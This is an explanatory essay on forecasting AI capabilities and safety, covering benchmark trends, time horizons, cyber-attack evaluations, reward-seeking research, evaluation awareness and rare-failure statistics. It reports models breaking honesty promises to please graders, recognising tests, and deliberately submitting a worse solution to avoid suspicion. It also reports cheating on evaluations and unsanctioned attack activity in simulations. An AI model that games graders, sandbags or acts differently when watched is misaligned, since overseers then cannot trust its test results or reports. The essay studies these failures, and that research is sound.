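score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

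C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together to the published scores. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests. The scale can therefore continue when an old benchmark saturates and a harder one replaces it.

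The formula determines only differences in capability, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving two older models scores of 130 and 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a = 0.1 and a difficulty of 169, a model with a capability of 169 would score 50%, and a model five points higher would score 62%. On a harder benchmark with the same a and a difficulty of 200, the same improvement would raise the score only from 4% to 7%.

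In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, beating both GPT-6 Astra's record of 169 and the earlier trend. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain should take a little over four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days, so the high score is less likely to be a fluke in testing one model.

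The index gives each model a single capability number, so it can't show that a model is unusually good at mathematics and unusually bad at reading charts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that most benchmark scores rise and fall together, so the index is still a reasonable summary of general strength.

### How forecasters have done

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores. At the time, the best model solved 6.9% of MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. Minerva, a model Google trained on mathematical text, scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to the forecast for 2025. The forecast for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was also about ten points too low, but the forecasts for two tests of image and video recognition were within four points of the actual scores.

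The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 went much the same way. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, and 80 subject experts. When it later scored the forecasts for 2025, it looked up how much probability each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
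|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' habit of expecting slow change serves them well in politics but seems to have hurt them here. However, one general improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

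Forecasts of time horizons have been both too high and too low. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, had seen good arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expected 24 hours by the end of the year. She had raised her guess above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20. Within about two months, she concluded that her guess was still too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A forecast for models that answer without writing out their reasoning was even further off. Its median had the horizon passing 7 minutes by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts GPT-6 Astra at 15 to 40 minutes.

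*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of very fast progress. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that most of the descriptive ones were on track, but measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* recalled that the scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, by the end of August 2025, when the actual top score was about 75%. However, Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed of AI research is now several months ahead of the scenario. Whether *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow therefore depends on which outcome the grader picks and when.

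### Benchmarks against effects in the world

Only a few forecasts allow a comparison between benchmark questions and questions about real effects. At the start of 2025, the forecasting project AI Digest surveyed more than 400 people on both. Their median forecasts for most benchmarks were fairly close to the actual results. They expected the leading AI companies to have a combined yearly revenue of about $16 billion, roughly half the actual figure of about $30 billion, and they overestimated how many Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem. The benchmark forecasts were more accurate in that survey, but one year and a handful of related questions are too little evidence that benchmarks are easier to predict in general. The MATH forecast shows that benchmark results can also surprise forecasters.

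The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, should eventually allow a fairer test, because the same experts answer both kinds of question. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in 2024. Nobody can score that forecast yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

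Forecasters also give very different dates for what AI will be able to do and what society will do with it. In the large expert survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so a small change between two surveys means very little.

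The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 gives a much earlier forecast. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Previously, the member who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast depends largely on that estimate.

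### AI models as forecasters

AI models have read so much of the research on AI that they might forecast its progress better than people do. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues tested how well models forecast science in general. Their test, CUSP, uses 4,760 advances in eight sciences from January 2024 to March 2026. Six models predicted whether an advance would happen, by what technical route and when. The main results cover advances that became public after each model's training data ended.

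The models were good at recognising the route to an advance. GPT-5.4 picked the right one out of four 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. No model was right more than 52.6% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. In one example, GPT-5.4 gave a low probability to a finding about opioid drugs because the claim was so narrow, but the finding appeared by the deadline. Giving the models more background from before the event helped but did not close the gap.

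The models also dated advances too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for the older GPT-4o. The test's design may explain part of this error. Every advance in the set had become public by March 2026, so a model that sensibly allowed for later dates would look late on average, even if it was well calibrated. The result on whether advances happen is harder to explain by the design. Wu and colleagues don't report AI separately in their main results, so CUSP is only indirect evidence about forecasts of AI. Still, the hospital shouldn't treat a chatbot's date for a capability as an expert opinion.

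### Why a trend can bend

A straight line on a logarithmic chart can result from several causes that grow at different rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that horizons grow tenfold a year, and that on the logarithmic scale 60% of this growth comes from more compute and 40% from better methods. If money or electricity runs short and the contribution of compute halves, growth drops to 10^0.7, or about fivefold, a year. After two years, horizons will have grown about 25-fold instead of 100-fold. Forecasters could not foresee this slowdown from the old chart alone, because it shows only the combined effect of the two causes.

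New training methods can speed up a trend for a while. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts growth in time horizons at about ten times a year, up from three times before 2024, and attributes the change to reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a large part of developers' compute. A developer that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can do ten times as much of it with 9% more compute in total, but one that already uses half needs 5.5 times the total. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

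AI that speeds up AI research could change the trend further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times on that one task.

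Faster tasks don't speed up a whole laboratory by the same factor. If a share f of research time goes to work that AI makes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

When half the time goes to waiting for experiments, the overall speed can't more than double, even if AI does everything else instantly. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, it concluded that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

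The available data can be read in more than one way. METR's chart shows a version of the ECI for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. Mowshowitz says that with the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when the Mythos model arrived and no other change in pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew the chart found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the full data well. A jump raises the forecast for 2028 by a fixed amount, while a steeper slope adds more every month. If the best ECI score rises from 174 at 14 points a year, it will reach about 203 by the end of 2028. At 29 points a year, the recent rate on METR's chart, it would reach about 234.

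Whether the pace then keeps increasing depends on a loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the twofold speed-up as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the loop almost immediately, but he still thinks compute could limit it later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, where extra research labour can't replace compute. He therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will accelerate afterwards.

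### How far to trust a straight line

METR's exponential trend has good statistical support. For models from 2019 to March 2025, a straight line on the logarithmic chart fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also finds a single exponential on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, although language models supplied its estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The long-run trend has continued through several changes in how developers build models. Forecasters who expected something more dramatic in 2025, or something much slower in 2022, did worse than a simple extrapolation would have. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project calls METR's measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

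But a good fit in the past can't rule out a levelling-off. Growth towards a ceiling K often follows

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where r is the growth rate and t₀ is the moment when h reaches half of K. Long before t₀, this is almost exactly K·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(rt), an ordinary exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving t₀ later by ln 2 / r leaves the early curve practically unchanged. Early data therefore can't reveal the ceiling, and METR gives this as a reason not to fit such a curve. The same fact means that an excellent exponential fit is weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

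The scale is another assumption. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way temperature does, so claims about "exponential" progress partly reflect the choice of measure. On Fithian's curve, for example, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equal on METR's chart. A line that is straight on one reasonable scale will bend on another, and extrapolating on the two scales will give different dates for the same milestone.

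For a buyer, the most important practical objection comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. For the same models at 80% success, horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, but real work often has neither. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) separately tested six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

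Naam's comparison has weaknesses too, and he responds to several of them. The conversion from ECI to time horizon adds error, Anthropic may be ahead of the other two companies, and some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

If the gap were constant, a forecaster could correct for it by shifting the trend line. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would run 18 months behind the benchmark. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence. If the pattern continues, though, the hospital will need a separate trend for real work, and almost nobody publishes the data for one yet.

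## From the safety of today's models to the safety of later ones

The hospital needs the 2028 model to recognise dangerous doses and to tell the pharmacist when it couldn't finish a check, for instance because a kidney test was missing from the record. Capability trends mostly help predict how well later models will recognise dangerous doses. A model that is better at medicine and arithmetic will probably catch more mistakes, but it could be just as likely as its predecessor, or more likely, not to report an unfinished check.

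### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers distinguish a model's capabilities from its tendencies, or propensities. A capability is what a model can do when testers get its best performance. A tendency is how often it behaves in a certain way when it could behave differently.

Developers try to raise capabilities in every generation, whatever training method they use, so the past trend in capabilities has a steady cause. A model's tendencies have no such cause, because they depend on which behaviour training rewards, and developers can change that unintentionally. For example, if a new training method rewards a model for finishing more tasks, the model may start to hide the ones it didn't finish.

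Even the direction of a change in safety can be unclear. When GPT-6 Astra succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, OpenAI said that the new model was far less likely to bypass safety restrictions, as SecurityWeek reported. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in a September post that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be right, because the tests put the model in different situations. A forecaster who extrapolated from Sol and Astra to 2028 would predict improving safety from OpenAI's result and worsening safety from AISI's.

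### When earlier models all score zero

Dangerous capabilities change in a more consistent direction, but they can still surprise forecasters. AISI tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

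GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's report on the test (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

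A forecaster with only the earlier failures would have had no trend to extrapolate. Suppose three successive models have true success rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, and each makes 12 attempts. There is a 98.7% chance that all 36 attempts fail, which would also happen if none of the models could succeed. Three generations later, the success rate will be 50% if the odds of success keep growing tenfold per generation, but still zero if the models have made no progress.

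Measuring partial progress can reveal a trend across models. The Last Ones is a task with 32 steps, and AISI counts how many a model completes before it gets stuck. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. A forecaster who knew only the completion rates could not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model that couldn't complete a single step.

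It is harder to forecast full success from the average number of steps completed. If every step were equally difficult and independent of the others, an average of 16 steps would imply a 95.3% success rate per step and a 22% chance of finishing all 32. An average of 22 steps would imply 97.6% per step and a 46% chance of finishing. The actual rates of finishing were 0% and 30%. With about ten attempts per model, bad luck could explain both shortfalls, but so could a few especially hard steps near the end. To distinguish between these explanations, a forecaster would need to know where each attempt stopped.

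Easier tasks can show a trend as well. The security company Irregular sorts its challenges into four levels, and neither Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any at the top one. At the lower levels, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, there was clear progress:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

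Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Irregular's difficulty levels therefore don't closely match what is hard for these models, and gains at the lower levels are a poor guide to when a model will first solve an elite challenge.

AISI also measures cyber skill with a time horizon, like METR's. This measure rises gradually, but the forecasts were still too low. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raised expected growth from 2.8 to 5.9 times a year, and the next models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend.

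### What the network result depends on

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards before testing them on Zero Energy. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result shows that the models can carry out most of such an attack on their own. It doesn't measure how likely a criminal using the public version would be to break into a network that staff are watching.

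AISI reports that raising the usual limits on its agents' computing power changes both their measured capability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve. A trend can therefore change because testers changed the limits. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success rate can reflect both skill and a tendency to take forbidden shortcuts.

Safeguards improved along with skill. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the models' cyber restrictions, Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share of requests that were not refused fell by almost four fifths. But better refusals don't cancel out the gain in skill on a network like Zero Energy, where an attacker using Sol would have failed even if the model had complied every time.

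Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so forecasters also want to know how far such models trail the best closed ones. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, open-weight models will match the cyber skills of today's best closed model in about half a year. But a lag that held during steady progress may not hold after a sudden jump, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps.

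### Following one tendency through training

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, used to focus on testing existing models for it. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), such tests are now its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo now mainly studies how changes in training affect behaviour.

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's attempts. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. Nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

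To separate them, the researchers made the model's beliefs about the grader differ from its beliefs about everyone else. They took saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then did coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it, in about 300 attempts per condition.

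| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Promise-breaking became much more common in one column, but fell from 24% to 9% among the copies with a grader that favored honesty. The model had become more dependent on what it believed the grader wanted. A tester who looked only at the copies with the honesty-favoring grader would have missed this, and might have forecast that more training would make the model more honest.

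The researchers used harmless coding preferences, such as double quotation marks, to test whether the late checkpoint was more easily swayed by documents of any kind. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. When the documents instead gave users and the leadership conflicting preferences, their effect changed little during training. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, with versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating versions.

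These results come from one company's training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The promise test compares only two checkpoints, so it can't show whether the gap grows steadily or levels off. Training on the documents also reduced promise-breaking in some conditions, including both for the early checkpoint, possibly because the documents made honesty more prominent. So the gaps are more informative than the individual percentages.

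*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, comparing published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The method or amount of training may explain the difference. A forecaster therefore can't assume that reinforcement learning always makes models more reward-seeking.

### Which habits training strengthens

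To extend such a result to later models, forecasters need to know why reward-seeking grew. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework that breaks the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures that cause it. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work in many environments. Reward-seeking is such a strategy because every training environment has a grader.

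A much simpler selection model shows the logic. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of training T equally among K environments. A general strategy gains strength at rate g throughout. A trick that works in only one environment gains strength at rate h, but only during that environment's share of the training, T/K. After training, the odds of the model using the general strategy over the trick in that environment are

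odds after = odds before × exp(gT − hT/K)

Suppose the general strategy starts out 100 times rarer than the trick, with gT = 10 and hT = 20, so the trick earns twice as much reward where it works. With two environments, the two gains are equal and the general strategy stays 100 times rarer. With four environments, it becomes about 1.5 times as common as the trick, and with ten, 30 times as common. The total amount of training is the same in all three cases.

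Another toy model, in *Physics of RL*, supports the same conclusion. In it, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, it dominates by the end if training is varied enough. The variety needed, plotted against the initial frequency of reward-seeking, follows a roughly straight line on a log-log plot. If real training behaved like this, researchers could measure the line in small models and extend it to larger ones, as they do with scaling laws for loss.

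Researchers could test the prediction by training copies of one model with the same compute and the same kind of grader, changing only the number of environments, and then measuring reward-seeking with the contrasting documents. If reward-seeking didn't rise with the number of environments, the prediction would be wrong, at least for that kind of training. The researchers would first have to check that reward-seeking sometimes occurs in the starting model and earns extra reward, because training can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs or never earns extra reward. Without this check, defenders of the theory could explain away any negative result. The Olmo comparison didn't test the prediction in this way, because it compared a model before and after training and did not vary the number of environments.

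Even if the prediction is right, the hospital can't use it yet. A forecast for 2028 would need to include how varied the supplier's training will be, what its graders will reward and what safety training will follow.

### Signals measured beforehand

The training data and the model's internals provide some clues earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes forecasting a model's behaviour as one of the safety uses of studying how it learns.

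*Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, gives an example of a signal that developers can measure before fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). The researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it showed a trait, such as flattery, and while it didn't. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, which represents the trait. For each prompt x in the planned training data, they compared the answer y in the data with the answer y′ that the model would give anyway:

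score = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

Here, *a* is the model's average internal activity over an answer. A high score means that training on the data would move the model towards the trait, and models trained on higher-scoring data did show more of it. The method can flag harmful examples that look innocent to people. But it needs the training data and a model to run them through, and it works only for traits somebody has thought to look for.

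A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning also helps to predict its behaviour afterwards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, covers 318 runs on this question. The fine-tuned model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) was informative about the final model's alignment, but reinforcement learning could still change it dramatically. Developers can use this evidence to choose which version to train further, but they still have to test the final model.

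Methods for correcting bad tendencies may carry over to larger models better than the tendencies themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had developed them on. A developer may therefore be able to reuse a correction on a somewhat larger model. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks, and the next generation of models may have problems that nobody has measured.

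### A release plan overtaken by alignment tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

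A forecast based on the capability trend would have predicted the release of another, stronger Astra model in October. The earlier model's safety record contained no obvious warning either. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessors against attempts to bypass its restrictions, and the company already required models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use them. The next model then failed a later check on different behaviour.

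This case is weak evidence that later models are becoming less aligned, because either a worse model or a stricter standard could lead to such a decision, and OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The setback was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The case is better evidence that safety can change noticeably between two closely related models, and that a buyer who signs a contract for a particular date also depends on a test result.

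### When a model recognises the test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in use as it does when tested. This becomes doubtful if the model can tell testing from use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may recognize a test because the scenario is too tidy or offers an unusually convenient chance to misbehave.

Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognises, r its rate of bad behaviour in those cases and u its rate in the others. The test then shows

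measured rate = a·r + (1 − a)·u

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate of misbehaviour in use is u. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's model recognises 10% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 4% of the cases it doesn't recognise. Its measured rate is 3.6%. A later model also never misbehaves in tests it recognises, but it recognises 95% of them and misbehaves in 8% of the cases it doesn't recognise, so its measured rate is 0.4%. The measured rate has fallen to a ninth of what it was, while the rate in use has doubled.

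Models could distinguish tests from real use fairly well by 2025. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.92 for people, where guessing gives 0.5. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models had become more likely over the previous year to distinguish tests from deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

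Agents can also learn a lot about where they are running. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed-off test environment and tried to hide its surroundings. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Højmark and colleagues saw how recognizing a test can affect a model's answer. One model reasoned that graders would reward following the users' preference, so it gave the right answer from the motive that the test was meant to detect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. They put the information about the grader into training documents instead of the prompt partly to reduce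 the risk that models would recognize the test.

Scores for skill can also be unreliable. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report about a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Recognizing a test may also make a model look worse. A model that takes a scenario for a harmless exercise might act more recklessly than it would with real patients, so the test would overstate the danger. Because r can be higher or lower than u, testers can't correct for awareness by adding the same number of points to every score.

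A common reply is that developers should draw their tests from real use. They can take past conversations, remove the old model's last answer, let the new model write its own and check it for problems. OpenAI researchers describe this approach in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). Such tests contain the typing errors, half-finished requests and routine tasks of ordinary work, so the model has far fewer signs that it is being tested. The hospital could similarly run each new model on last year's prescriptions, including those with missing test results, before any patient depends on it.

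Replaying past interactions with a new model narrows the gap between testing and real use, but it doesn't help with every risk. A developer can't replay a real attack on a company to see whether the model would finish it, and very rare failures may not appear in any sample of practical size. Replay is harder for agents because the new model may take an action the old one didn't, and someone then has to simulate what happens next. Past data also can't include situations that are new since it was collected, such as prescriptions for drugs that reach the market in 2028.

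### Whether safety scores add anything to a capability forecast

Some safety scores rise predictably from one generation of models to the next, but they may only reflect general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then compared it with the model's scores on various safety benchmarks. Scores for moral knowledge and truthfulness were strongly correlated with capability. On a measure of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

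Later work suggests that the answer depends on the test. In the comparison by Desai and colleagues, a measure of social bias agreed more with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. Refusals seem to depend more on how a developer trains the model. Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models with the best trade-offs, although it was not the most capable of them. A model that refuses everything would score 100%, so refusal rates should be read alongside the rate of compliance with harmless requests, which was 81.5% for Beam.

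To find out whether a safety score is worth adding to a forecast, a forecaster can check how much it improves the prediction of an outcome in use, such as the share of unfinished checks that a model hides. Suppose capability and the safety score each have a correlation of 0.6 with that outcome, after the forecaster has turned the scales so that all the correlations are positive. Capability alone then explains 36% of the variation between models. If the correlation between capability and the safety score is c, the two together explain

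R² = (0.36 + 0.36 − 0.72c) / (1 − c²)

Adding the safety score raises the share from 36% to only 38% when c = 0.9, but to 60% when c = 0.2. A safety benchmark can therefore correlate well with the outcome and still add almost nothing to the prediction if it correlates too closely with capability.

A safety score that is redundant with capability can still measure real safety. Spotting a tenfold overdose takes skill, so a more capable model is safer in that respect, and the hospital can forecast this from the capability trend. It would need a separate measure for whether a model hides checks it didn't finish. It could ask the supplier to run a test for this, built from real prescriptions, on its last several models and at several points in their training. If the results rise and fall with each change of training method while capability climbs steadily, the hospital shouldn't extrapolate them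 to 2028. It should write the test into the contract and run it on the finished model.

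## From a few thousand tests to billions of uses

Suppose the finished model arrives in 2028 and misses no dangerous dose in a trial on 3,000 of last year's prescriptions. That is a good result, but the model could still fail a surprising number of times once it checks every prescription.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

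(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So np ≈ 3, and the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. That limit allows up to a million failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure, which is more than the number of uses.

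The hospital's test of 3,000 prescriptions is weaker than it seems. If only 1% of the prescriptions contained a dangerous dose, the model had 30 chances to miss one, and it could still be missing up to 9.5% of them. The hospital would learn much more by testing the model on 3,000 prescriptions it already knows are dangerous. Near-copies of the same prescription also add little. If the test set consists of 300 prescriptions in ten versions each, and the model treats all versions of a prescription alike, n is 300.

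### One query, many possible answers

Most safety tests give the model each query once. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer one time may get a harmful one the next. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, they first generated one answer by choosing the most probable word at each step, then drew 10,000 random answers.

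| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B on single answers, but repeated sampling shows a large difference between them. Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up over so many answers. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were safe. But the actual judge flagged answers from Olmo-3-7B for only 17.9% of requests, so such mistakes probably don't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

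### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

Elicitation probabilities contain information about failures that have not happened yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use them to forecast how risky the riskiest query will be among many more queries than a developer can test. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, by drawing many answers and counting how many show the behaviour.
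2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. With m test queries, a share of about i/(m + 1) of all queries should score above the i-th highest. Call this share the survival probability, S.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through the ten points.
5. For n future queries, set S to 1/n. The line then gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

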